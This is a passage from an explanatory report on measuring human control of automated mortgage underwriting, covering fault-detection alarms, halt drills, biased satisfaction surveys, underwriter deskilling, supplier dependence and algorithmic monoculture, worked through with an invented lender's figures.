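A simple alarm counts refusals. The invented lender's system normally recommends refusing an average of 150 of 500 applicants a day, and chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about ten. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 181. The tax-return fault adds 15 refusals a day, which raises the average to 165. The alarm then has about a 6% chance of going off on any one day, so it would take 16 working days on average to detect the fault.

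An alarm that counts only self-employed applicants would catch the fault much sooner. Normally the system recommends refusing 20 of the 50 each day, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the alarm goes off at 31 refusals. The fault raises the average to 35, which gives the alarm about a 92% chance of going off on the first day. If it did, and the lender still took half a day to halt the system, the fault would affect 750 decisions instead of 3,250.

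If the lender watches 20 groups with narrow alarms like these, one will go off by chance about every two months. That is manageable if the first response is to check ten files, but not if every alarm switches off the system. The lender could check some files after one alarm, suspend the affected rule if those files contain the same error, and switch everything off if staff can't establish how far the error extends.

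Refusal counts wouldn't have caught the Equifax fault quickly, because many scores changed only slightly. A better check compares scores for the same applicant from two bureaus. For example, if the difference between them normally has a standard deviation of 30 points, and a fault lowers 12% of one bureau's scores by an average of 15 points, the average difference shifts by 1.8 points. With 500 applicants a day, the standard error after one day is about 1.3 points, too large to distinguish the shift from chance. After five days it falls to 0.6 points, a third of the shift. A lender running this check could have had good reason to question the scores within about a week, long before Equifax told anyone.

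A statistical alarm would not find an error as rare as three borrowers a month being wrongly recorded as dead. To catch rare errors, the lender needs rules that check for contradictions, such as recent phone calls from a borrower recorded as dead.

### Drills

An untested alarm, like an untested stop button, may not work. To test it, the assessor feeds altered files into a copy of the system and records how long the alarm takes to go off and to reach someone with the authority to act. Some tests should take place on a Friday evening, with the usual manager on leave. The assessor can also ask staff on the supplier's emergency line to confirm how they would respond, without asking them to stop anything.

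The lender can go further with a live halt, switching the real system off for half a day after giving staff some notice, and measuring the time until the last automated decision. If the fallback capacity is 240 files a day, underwriters should finish 120 during the halt. If they finish only 84, the true capacity is nearer 168 a day, and a ten-day stop would leave 3,320 files waiting instead of 2,600.

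Even that may be optimistic, because people can work unusually hard for half a day. The assessor should include seeded test files to check whether staff still make good decisions at that speed. Underwriters who seldom work without a recommendation may have lost some of their skill, which a count of finished files won't show.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers the process and cost of transferring control and ways to verify it. NIST's more practical guide recommends regularly reviewing the thresholds for switching a system off and the plans for a backup, preserving material for later investigation, finding the root cause, and setting criteria for returning a repaired system to use. NIST is revising the framework behind the guide. Neither document gives mortgage lenders a maximum time for halting a system, so each lender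 must set and justify its own.

The invented lender could reasonably restart the system once the repaired version has rerun all 3,250 affected files and underwriters have checked 100 of the results by hand, half of them from self-employed applicants. Wells Fargo's failed repair shows why someone other than the person who made the correction should check the results.

The same rerun makes a recall manageable, provided the lender has kept the original documents and the data the system used. If 98 recommendations change, staff can review those files in 49 hours at half an hour each. A lender that has kept only the final decisions can't tell which files the fault affected, so it would have to collect the documents again and decide all 3,250 files by hand. At 17.5 minutes each, that would take its ten underwriters more than 13 working days. To check whether a lender has kept enough records, the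 assessor can choose 20 decisions from last year and ask staff to reproduce them.

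## How is satisfaction measured among bank staff and applicants?

To measure satisfaction, a lender has to ask people, so the result depends on whom it asks and what it asks about. Catch rates, appeal reach and halt times, by contrast, come mostly from the lender's records and tests.

McCormack and Bendechache include satisfaction among the things to assess, but it is weaker evidence of control than the other measures. The self-employed designer may be happy with a quick approval that nobody checked, or angry about a correct refusal by a careful underwriter.

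### One question, six possible meanings

If a lender asks "How satisfied were you?", some people will answer about the decision and others about the website. Separate questions avoid this.

| Measure | A question for applicants | A question for underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the result | Are you satisfied with the decision? | Are the lender's final decisions good ones? |
| Satisfaction with the process | Leaving the decision aside, how well did we handle your application? | Does the system make your work better or worse? |
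| Perceived fairness | Could you put your side of the case? | Does the system treat similar applicants alike? |
| Trust | Would you rely on us to judge your next application properly? | Would you accept a recommendation without opening the file? |
| Understanding | Which figure counted most against you? | On which files is the system least reliable? |
| Ease of use | Was it easy to send us your documents? | Is it easy to change a recommendation? |

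The questions about understanding have right answers, so the lender should mark them. Asking people whether they understood mostly measures their confidence.

Psychologists divide perceived fairness into the fairness of the outcome, the procedure, the information people receive and the way others treat them. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment on loan refusals, used seven questions on procedure alone. These covered whether the applicant could express their views, influence the outcome and get it corrected, and whether the process was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate factors. A lender that averages the seven answers could miss that applicants find its process consistent but feel they have no say in it.

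Trusting someone is also different from thinking them trustworthy. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, divide perceived trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. An applicant may consider the underwriter able and honest but doubt that someone who works for the lender cares about her interests.

### Scales for staff

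The best-known usability questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised in 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as finding it needlessly complex. With $x_i$ as the rating of statement $i$,

$$\text{score} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right].$$

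An underwriter who rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable one 2 produces a score of 75. The scale runs from 0 to 100, but scores aren't percentages. Answering 3 throughout gives a score of 50. The average across many published tests is about 68, so 75 is moderately good.

None of the ten statements covers whether the system's results are correct or whether users can reject them, so software that lets staff accept a recommendation with one click could score very well. An assessor could make the scale more relevant to control by having underwriters complete it after accepting ten recommendations and again after overriding ten. Scores of 84 and 41 would show that the lender has made recommendations much easier to accept than to override.

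Researchers often measure trust with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust (for example, that the system is deceptive) and seven express trust (for example, that it is reliable). Researchers commonly reverse the ratings for the five distrust statements, then average all 12. Unlike a higher usability score, a higher trust score isn't always better, because staff should distrust an unreliable system.

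The lender can check this by measuring trust separately for each type of file. Suppose the invented lender's AI makes 300 errors, 93 on 1,000 self-employed applicants (9.3%) and 207 on the other 9,000 (2.3%). If underwriters rate their trust at 5.5 on average for self-employed files and 5.6 for the rest, they have hardly noticed that the AI is four times as likely to be wrong about the self-employed.

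Neither scale covers the working conditions that let people use their power to override. An assessor could add statements such as these:

- I have enough time to check a recommendation I doubt.
- I can easily open the documents behind it.
- My manager would back me if I approved a loan for good reasons and the borrower later defaulted.
- I know whom to tell if the system keeps making the same mistake.

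The most useful question to add may be one about behaviour: "In the past month, how many recommendations did you accept although you thought they were wrong?" Any answer above zero suggests a failure of control that the override rate doesn't measure. The assessor should then ask what stopped the underwriter from overriding.

These questions aren't an established scale, so the lender should report the results for each question separately instead of combining them into an "oversight score". The invented lender has only ten underwriters, so a manager could easily guess who said they wouldn't be backed. Someone outside the company should collect the answers and pass on only the totals. Underwriters may still not know how much time a proper check takes. The lender should compare their answers with the timings and with what happened to colleagues whose overrides went wrong.

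### Who answers the mortgage industry's surveys?

J.D. Power, an American market research company, runs the most prominent survey of new mortgage borrowers. Its average satisfaction score in 2026 was 760 out of 1,000, the same as in 2025, according to *Borrower problems are surfacing later, at closing, JD Power finds* (Sexton, 2026). Chase scored highest, at 789. Trust and communication fell slightly, and 88% of borrowers said they had a main point of contact, down from 91%. Among borrowers who had problems, a larger share reported them after approval or on closing day, when the sale is completed.

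J.D. Power's satisfaction score combines communication, digital channels, trust, ease of doing business, the lender's staff and whether the loan met the borrower's needs. Lenders pay for the research by subscription. According to the company's page for prospective buyers, *U.S. Mortgage Origination Satisfaction Study*, only subscribers can license the award for a high ranking to use in their advertising. That doesn't show that the rankings favour subscribers. But the company sells the study as a way to gain referrals and repeat business, and lenders get little of either from applicants they refuse.

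J.D. Power's *Mortgage Customer Satisfaction Surges as Originators Adopt Advisory Style Approach to Lending* (2025) reports results from 10,067 customers who had taken out or refinanced a mortgage in the previous 12 months, so refused applicants appear in the sample only if they later got a mortgage elsewhere. If the invented lender took part, its 7,070 approved applicants could be in the sample, but the survey would not show how it treated the other 2,930.

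The score also moves for reasons unrelated to control. It had jumped 33 points in 2025, and J.D. Power's Bruce Gehrke told Sexton that he had expected it to fall back. He attributed part of the high 2026 score to strong competition for new loans and low volumes, which let lenders give each borrower more attention. A rise in interest rates could therefore raise the score by reducing the number of borrowers.

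The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) gave mortgage lenders 74 out of 100 in 2025, one of the lowest scores of any industry it measures (*Rocket Mortgage Leads Mortgage Lenders as Human Touch Still Matters*, 2025). Gehrke, however, says that mortgage satisfaction is among the highest J.D. Power finds in financial services. Both can be right because they compare mortgages with different industries, and a lender can cite whichever comparison is more favorable.

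J.D. Power also surveys people who are already repaying a mortgage. In 2026, they gave the companies that administer their loans an average score of 607, up 11 points, according to NMP's *Mortgage Servicer Satisfaction Rises Despite Borrower Strain* (2026). That is 153 points below the score from new borrowers. Wells Fargo's faulty formula denied loan modifications to people at this stage, but an overall score would be unlikely to reveal a few hundred wrongful refusals.

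Lifestory Research's *2026 America's Most Trusted®* (2026) comes closer to including refused applicants. It ranks 15 lenders on 13,701 opinions from people who had shopped for mortgage services in the past year, whether or not they got a loan. But it measures trust in a brand, which people can have without applying to that lender.

### How a survey turns 72% into 82%

A lender that surveys every applicant can still get the wrong answer, because people with good news are more likely to reply. Suppose 85% of the invented lender's 7,070 approved applicants are satisfied and 30% of them answer its survey. Of the 2,930 refused applicants, 40% are satisfied and 5% answer. If satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer, the survey gives

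$$\frac{(7{,}070\times 0.30\times 0.85)+(2{,}930\times 0.05\times 0.40)}{(7{,}070\times 0.30)+(2{,}930\times 0.05)}\approx\frac{1{,}803+59}{2{,}121+147}\approx 82\%.$$

The true figure is

$$\frac{(7{,}070\times 0.85)+(2{,}930\times 0.40)}{10{,}000}\approx 72\%.$$

Refused applicants make up 29% of all applicants but only 6% of the replies. The usual margin of error, about 1.6 percentage points for 2,268 replies, does not account for this imbalance, so the lender would confidently report 82% satisfaction and be off by ten percentage points.

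The simplest fix is to report the two groups separately, as 85% and 40%. Separate figures also prevent misleading trends. If the lender refused 1,000 more people next month and satisfaction in each group stayed the same, overall satisfaction would fall to 67% even though the lender handled applications no worse. A survey of borrowers alone would still show 85%.

If the lender needs a single figure, it can weight the replies. Each approved applicant who answered represents 7,070 ÷ 2,121, or about 3.3 people, while each refused applicant who answered represents 2,930 ÷ 147, or about 20. This weighting brings the estimate back to 72%. The margin of error grows to about 2.6 points because the 147 replies from refused applicants now carry 29% of the weight. Getting 20% of refused applicants to answer would bring it back down to about 1.6 points.

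Weighting can't correct for differences within a group between those who reply and those who don't. Suppose dissatisfied refused applicants are twice as likely to reply as satisfied ones, at 6% against 3%. Only 25% of the refused applicants who reply will be satisfied, and the weighted estimate will be too low, at 67%. The lender could detect this by phoning a random 100 of the refused applicants who didn't reply and comparing their answers with those of the refused applicants who did. It should also survey people who withdrew before a decision, as some may have given up because the process was too slow or confusing.

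### What makes an automated refusal seem fair?

In a 2023 experiment, Yurrita and colleagues varied explanations and appeals independently to separate their effects, which customer surveys can't do because lenders often offer both. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional applicant who had been refused a bank loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants learned how much each factor had counted and what would have led to approval, while others saw only which information the bank had requested. The bank either relied on software alone or had an employee check cases where the software's confidence was low. Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could have a different person decide again on the same information.

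Explanations made the information seem much fairer, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, and further analysis gave moderate evidence that it had no effect on how fair the procedure seemed. In exploratory results, involving an employee made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. Yet 75 of the 267 participants wrote that they wanted more human involvement, for instance so that Kim could talk to someone.

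Even with an appeal, people didn't feel that Kim had much say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could send new information and −0.65 if a new person would decide. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also negative in every version.

Participants rated the two kinds of appeal about equally fair overall, though a new reviewer with the same file could easily repeat the first one's mistake, as with a second look. Participants knew only that Kim could appeal, not how many appeals succeeded, so their ratings measure how fair the offer of an appeal seems. A lender that rejects every appeal could get the same ratings as one that examines each properly.

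The later experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, which concerned a city's search for illegal holiday rentals rather than loans, found more benefit from human involvement. Its 223 participants rated decision-makers that combined people and AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone. Participants who perceived more ability and integrity also tended to give higher fairness ratings. The results may differ from those of the loan experiment because of the subject or because of the person's role. An employee who sees only the cases that are difficult for the software may not reassure an applicant whose own case was easy.

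In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) assigned 777 Americans to one of four scenarios, including one in which a company used an estimate of default risk to set a mortgage rate. In that scenario, 72.5% found it at least somewhat acceptable for people to make the assessment, and 46.2% found it acceptable for an automated system to do so. Participants valued a person's ability to consider younger adults, immigrants and gig workers with short credit histories, but worried that an employee's mood or prejudice could affect the rate.

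The study didn't offer participants the arrangement most lenders claim to have, in which a person reviews the AI's recommendation. When participants had to trade accuracy against equal treatment in the mortgage scenario, 75% chose the more accurate options, although these came with moderate or strong bias towards one group. Popular approval can't settle what a lender should do, because American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, however many customers accept it.

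### Customers who trusted the banker

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that measured what customers did rather than how they felt. The experiment concerned advice on investing in personal loans, so it is only indirect evidence about loan applicants. A machine-learning model produced the first version of the advice. Bankers then saw this advice and had the final say over a second version. They changed the type of advice but didn't lower its average quality.

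The researchers next approached customers in the bank's branches, gave them money to invest and asked for their first choices. They then randomly assigned each customer to receive advice from the AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from a banker whose use of AI the researchers didn't mention. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments. They followed advice they thought came from a banker alone about as closely as the joint advice, so knowing that AI was also involved made little difference. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but found no sign that people expected better advice.

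Following the advice made these customers better off because it was good, but the same reaction to bad advice would be harmful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a banker's involvement can reduce aversion to algorithms "for better or worse". At a mortgage lender, the designer might accept a refusal based on the wrong profit figure because the letter had an underwriter's name on it, even if the underwriter spent only ten seconds on her file. Nobody in the savings-bank experiment was refused anything, so a lender would have to test this with its own letters.

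### Happier people and weaker control

Suppose the invented lender introduces a clearer screen for underwriters and a warmer refusal letter. Six months later, its measures look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff usability score | 68 | 81 |
| Catch rate on seeded test files | 60% | 45% |
| Satisfaction among refused applicants | 40% | 50% |
| Appeals per month | 147 | 90 |
| Successful appeals | 44 | 27 |
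| Appeal reach, with 267 wrongful refusals | 16% | 10% |

Staff satisfaction can fall when human control improves. Underwriters like the screen because it summarises the tax return and puts the "accept" button beside the summary, but they open the return less often, so they miss more errors. Asking staff for a second opinion on the file, or testing them with files that contain planted errors, might help them catch more errors but also annoy them.

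The letter thanks applicants for their patience, gives a smooth account of the decision and names the underwriter. More applicants accept their refusal, including 17 who would have appealed and won. The reversal rate is still 30%, so a manager who looks only at satisfaction and the reversal rate will think the letter has worked.

This example is invented, and there is little direct evidence on whether pleasing explanations deter justified appeals against mortgage refusals. The British trial by Belton and colleagues makes such an effect plausible, because people who saw more explanation felt better informed but often missed more of the algorithm's bad reasoning. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that researchers should judge explanations in relation to people's right to contest a decision, rather than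 as ends in themselves. She also wants explanations to cover why an organisation built and adopted the system, since applicants may object to those reasons as well as to their own results.

A lender can test a new refusal letter by sending the old and new versions to random halves of its refused applicants and auditing a sample of the refusals in each half. A good letter may reduce appeals from people the lender refused correctly, which saves them time and false hope, but it should not reduce appeals from people refused wrongly. The total number of appeals doesn't show which group is appealing less.

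### The case for caring how people feel

Perceived fairness arguably matters in itself. A mortgage decision affects where a person lives, and being heard is part of being treated with respect, whether or not it changes the result. In the loan experiment, how fair the procedure seemed predicted overall fairness about three times as strongly as how fair the information seemed. Perceived fairness also matters in practice because people who expect unfair treatment may never apply, and neither the decision log nor the appeal figures include them.

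This is a good reason to measure perceived fairness and to act on a low score, even when the lender's decisions are accurate. But a high score doesn't make up for a low catch rate, because an applicant whose profit the software misread has still lost the house. The argument also depends on applicants having true beliefs about how their cases were handled. An applicant who feels respected because she thinks an underwriter studied her case would probably feel deceived if she learned that nobody had opened it.

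The lender can test how much its satisfaction score depends on what applicants believe about the underwriter's review. It could ask a sample of refused applicants how fair the process was, tell them how long the underwriter had the file open and which documents the underwriter read, then ask again. If the average falls, for example from 4.8 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale, the lender should report the second figure and give its underwriters more time.

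## How can dependence on the system be measured, in one lender and across the market?

Dependence is the degree to which a lender, its staff or a whole market could not make sound decisions without the system. Staff and applicants may be happy with a system even if the lender can no longer work without it. Dependence is hard to see while the system runs well, so an assessor has to test for it at three levels.

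| Level | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Can underwriters still decide well unaided? | Accuracy on timed test files without the AI, repeated every year |
| Lender | Could the lender use something else? | Share of loans with no alternative route; time needed to replace a supplier |
| Market | Do lenders make the same mistakes about the same people? | Suppliers' market shares; share of equally risky applicants whom every lender refuses |

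### Can underwriters still decide without the AI?

The invented lender could give each of its ten underwriters 40 test files a year with the AI switched off. Underwriters would get 17.5 minutes for each file, the same as for a manual decision during a stop. The team would also decide 400 similar files with the AI's help. The two tests would take about 170 hours, or 1% of the team's working year.

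Suppose the share of correct decisions changes like this:

| | Without the AI | With the AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| Year 4 | 82% | 96% | 14 points |

The gap has grown by eight points, six of them because staff do worse on their own. A manager who looked only at decisions made with the AI would miss this decline and report an improvement. The 95% interval for the six-point fall is roughly 1 to 11 points, so 400 files a year are just enough to suggest a real decline, but far too few to show which underwriters have declined.

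The comparison works only if the files are equally difficult each year. The lender can write several years' files at the start and assign them to years at random, then update the correct answers if its credit policy changes. It should also report separately on the underwriters who took both tests, because a team can lose skill even if no individual does, when experienced people leave and their replacements have never decided a file alone.

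A single accuracy figure may also not show which skill an underwriter has lost. An underwriter who has relied on AI summaries for three years may still weigh income against debt sensibly but struggle to find a self-employed applicant's profit in a tax return. The test should therefore measure the two skills separately, by supplying only the original documents in some files and the correct figures in others.

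No published study seems to have tested mortgage underwriters in this way. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where AI helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

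A longer Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The before and after rates didn't differ significantly once the researchers allowed for other differences. Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients over the same three periods.

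The Norwegian result does not rule out a decline among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The evidence on less experienced doctors is also limited, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better colonoscopies later, but the study included only six doctors.

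Spotting a growth on a moving image is quite different from reading a tax return, so none of these percentages applies to underwriters. But the Norwegian design would suit a lender about to introduce a new AI tool, which could test its staff before, during and after a trial. A lender that has used automated underwriting for 20 years can no longer test its staff from before the change, so it can only start measuring now or compare them with underwriters elsewhere who still decide files by hand.

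### Can the lender replace its supplier?

Skilled underwriters are of limited use if the lender has no other way to complete the loan. The no-alternative share measures this:

$$\text{no-alternative share} = \frac{\text{approved loans the lender could not have made without the system}}{\text{all approved loans}}.$$

Suppose the invented lender normally sells all of its 7,070 approved loans a month to Fannie Mae, and 4,950 of them also meet Fannie Mae's conditions for manual underwriting. The other 2,120 (30%) depend on Desktop Underwriter, and hiring more underwriters wouldn't change that. If Freddie Mac's system would approve 1,700 of these and Freddie Mac would buy them, the remaining 420 loans give a no-alternative share of 6%. The lender can find its own figure by running a month of files through the second system and checking the rest against the manual conditions. It also has to check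 that it doesn't reach both systems through the same platform.

For a private supplier, the most useful figure is the exit gap, which is the time the lender needs to replace the supplier minus the notice the supplier has to give. Suppose the supplier must give three months' notice. The lender needs three months to choose a new supplier, four to connect its data, three to test the new system beside the old one, and one to train staff. That is 11 months, so the exit gap is eight. If 500 applications arrive each day and the lender's fallback can handle 240, the lender would have to turn away about 41,600 applications in that time.

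Negotiating 11 months' notice would close the gap in the contract, but it wouldn't help if the supplier went bankrupt. The lender could instead keep a second supplier connected and send it 25 files a day. This costs money every month, but most of the replacement work is already done if the lender has to switch, and the lender can regularly compare the two systems.

Regulators have only begun to examine how to measure dependence on AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, surveyed those authorities and received replies from 19 jurisdictions. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Board reports that many authorities monitored financial firms' use of outside AI suppliers, but it found little evidence that they examined in depth how easily a firm could replace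 one. The Board suggests comparing the cost and performance of competing services, and counting how many critical services rely on a single supplier or on closely connected ones.

A supplier can also replace the model without the lender noticing. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, warns that suppliers may change their models without adequate notice. The invented lender could check for this by having its software read the same 200 tax returns every week. If the software always gives the same answer to the same document, any change in the results means that someone has changed the system. If the software is built on a language model, its answers may vary slightly from run to run, so the lender would first have to measure the normal variation.

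The Board's 2025 report adds that open-weight models, which a lender can download and run on its own computers, may reduce dependence on a particular supplier. Closed models may tie the lender to the supplier's infrastructure. But a lender that runs its own model needs staff who can maintain it, and may depend on two or three engineers instead.

### How many lenders share the same systems?

Four underwriting systems evaluated about 87% of American mortgages made from 2018 to 2024, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a non-profit research organisation. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the Federal Housing Administration and the Department of Agriculture each have one. About a quarter of home-purchase loans were outside all the government-linked programmes that buy or back loans, but lenders still assessed them with one of these systems.

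Desktop Underwriter is the largest automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae's *Leading lending forward* puts its share at 62% of all conventional loans, meaning loans the government neither insures nor guarantees, over the same years. Freddie Mac says it provided funding through more than 1,000 lenders in the first half of 2025.

These figures cover only loans that lenders made, so they leave out refused applicants. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders do not always follow the systems' recommendations.

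Most lenders' systems also use credit records from the same three large bureaus, which is why the Equifax error affected so many lenders at once. Since 15 November 2025, Desktop Underwriter has not required a minimum credit score from an outside company. *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* explains that Fannie Mae's own model assesses the risk without using credit scores. This makes the market less dependent on the companies that calculate scores and more dependent on Fannie Mae's model. An error in a credit record can still make that model's assessment wrong.

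The best public figures on cloud and model suppliers come from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, summarised by the Financial Stability Board. They cover all UK financial services, not just mortgages. In 2024, outside companies had implemented 33% of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. Dependence on outside companies was growing fast but mostly involved less important work, since firms rated only about 16% of the uses those companies had implemented as highly material.

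### What the concentration index measures

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. If three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market, the index is

$$60^2 + 30^2 + 10^2 = 3{,}600 + 900 + 100 = 4{,}600.$$

The index is 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market and 100 when a hundred suppliers have 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, in this case about 2.2. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

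*Denial Rates in GSE AU Declined Slightly in 2023* (Bancroft, 2024) puts Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, at 72.6% of the mortgages that lenders made after an approval from Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system. Freddie Mac's system accounts for the other 27.4%, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these loans is about 6,020, the same concentration as a market with about 1.7 equal-sized suppliers. The index would be lower for the whole mortgage market, which also includes the two government systems and lenders' own models.

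The index can badly understate dependence when suppliers rely on the same companies. Suppose the suppliers with 30% and 10% both license their model from the same company. Lenders then have three suppliers but only two models, with shares of 60% and 40%, and the index for models is 5,200. If all three suppliers use the same cloud company, the index for cloud services is 10,000. An assessor should therefore calculate the index separately for data, models, underwriting systems and cloud services.

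The index also doesn't measure how easily lenders could switch suppliers. A supplier with 60% of the market may be easy to replace, while one with 5% may be the only company that can read a particular kind of tax return. The index can't show whether the systems make the same mistakes, either. Models that different companies train on the same past loans may make very similar errors, and lenders that use the same model may reach different decisions because their underwriters and credit policies differ.

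### When every lender refuses the same person

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. They worry most about outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get the same bad result from every decision-maker. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) first defined it mathematically.

Suppose many people each apply to three lenders, and each lender refuses 30% of them. If the decisions were independent, all three would refuse

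$$0.30 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 2.7\%$$

of applicants. If the three lenders always made the same decision, the figure would be 30%. Suppose the true figure is 12%. That is 12 ÷ 2.7, or 4.4 times as many as independence would produce.

This ratio is hard to compare between markets, because its maximum depends on the refusal rate. It can't exceed 11 when each lender refuses 30%. At 22%, which was the actual refusal rate in 2025 for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025*, it could reach almost 21. A steadier measure is how far the market has moved from independent decisions towards identical ones:

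$$\frac{12 - 2.7}{30 - 2.7} \approx 34\%.$$

The largest real-world test concerns job applications rather than loans. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers. All the employers used screening algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. The algorithms recommended rejecting about 42% of applications on average.

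Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. If the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate, about 3% would have. Of those who applied for ten, 4% got ten negative recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated a baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figures were significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

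They then had the company's algorithms assess about 940 of the applicants for every available position. Each applicant would have passed at least 52 of the 495 models, so nobody would have been rejected by all of them. But when the researchers simulated people applying for a realistic range of jobs, the share rejected everywhere fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

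Mortgage applicants are worse off than job applicants in that they cannot send 25 applications while a seller waits. They are also more likely to be assessed by the same model twice, because Desktop Underwriter assesses applications for a large part of the American market, while most pymetrics models served a single employer. However, a lender may still underwrite an application manually after Desktop Underwriter recommends refusal, though this is slower and costs the lender more.

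### Comparing people of equal risk

A high rate of joint refusals doesn't prove that lenders share mistakes. Every lender should refuse someone with no income, whatever software it uses. *Picking on the Same Person* acknowledges this with the example of people who try to become lawyers without passing the bar exam.

Refusal rates vary widely with credit history. The Pew Charitable Trusts cites a small Federal Reserve survey of mortgage applicants from 2013 to 2025, in which lenders refused 65% of those with a credit score below 620 and 20% of those with scores from 680 to 719. If these were the chances of refusal at each lender, three independent lenders would all refuse about 27% of the first group and less than 1% of the second.

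The 2.7% figure did not account for such differences. Suppose 10,000 people apply to all three lenders and fall into three groups by risk. The expected joint refusals are those that would occur if the lenders decided independently about people in the same group.

| | Applicants | Refused by each lender | Expected joint refusals | Actual joint refusals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 75% | 844 | 900 | 1.1 |
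| Medium risk | 3,000 | 30% | 81 | 210 | 2.6 |
| Low risk | 5,000 | 12% | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 30% | 934 | 1,200 | 1.3 |

Each lender still refuses 30% of applicants overall, and all three still refuse the same 12%. But the ratio has dropped from 4.4 to 1.3, because most of the people refused everywhere were high-risk applicants whom independent lenders would also have refused. The low-risk group is the one to investigate, because all three lenders refused the same 90 people in it, compared with about nine if they had decided independently.

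The hiring study has the same difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Joint rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while the real people in the pymetrics data surely differed in ability. Those differences, rather than the shared supplier, could explain some of the extra joint rejections.

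The assessor also needs a measure of risk that does not depend on the credit score the lenders use, such as an expert re-review of a sample of the people whom all three lenders refused. If the assessor sorts applicants by that score, a creditworthy person with a wrong score lands in the high-risk group, and her three refusals look justified.

A single lender can't do this, because it doesn't know where else its applicants applied. A regulator could, if it required lenders to report applications in a form it could match across lenders. The invented lender could get a rough idea by phoning 200 refused applicants after three months and asking whether they had found a loan elsewhere.

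### Is one shared system better than several?

A shared system treats the same file the same way at every lender and spreads the cost among them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), which is critical of monoculture, accepts that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems. The Pew Charitable Trusts credits the systems that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released in 1995 with lowering lenders' costs and helping them lend to more people. Auditors can also test one model far more thoroughly than a thousand. When lenders share a model, a single correction reaches all of them, but so does a single mistake.

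To illustrate the disagreement, suppose three lenders each have their own model. Each model wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and wrongly approves 10% of those who can't repay, and the models' errors are independent. Suppose also that a single model shared by all three lenders would halve both error rates.

| | Three separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants refused by any one lender | 10% | 5% |
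| Creditworthy applicants refused by all three | 0.1% | 5% |
| Applicants who can't repay but get at least one approval | 27% | 5% |

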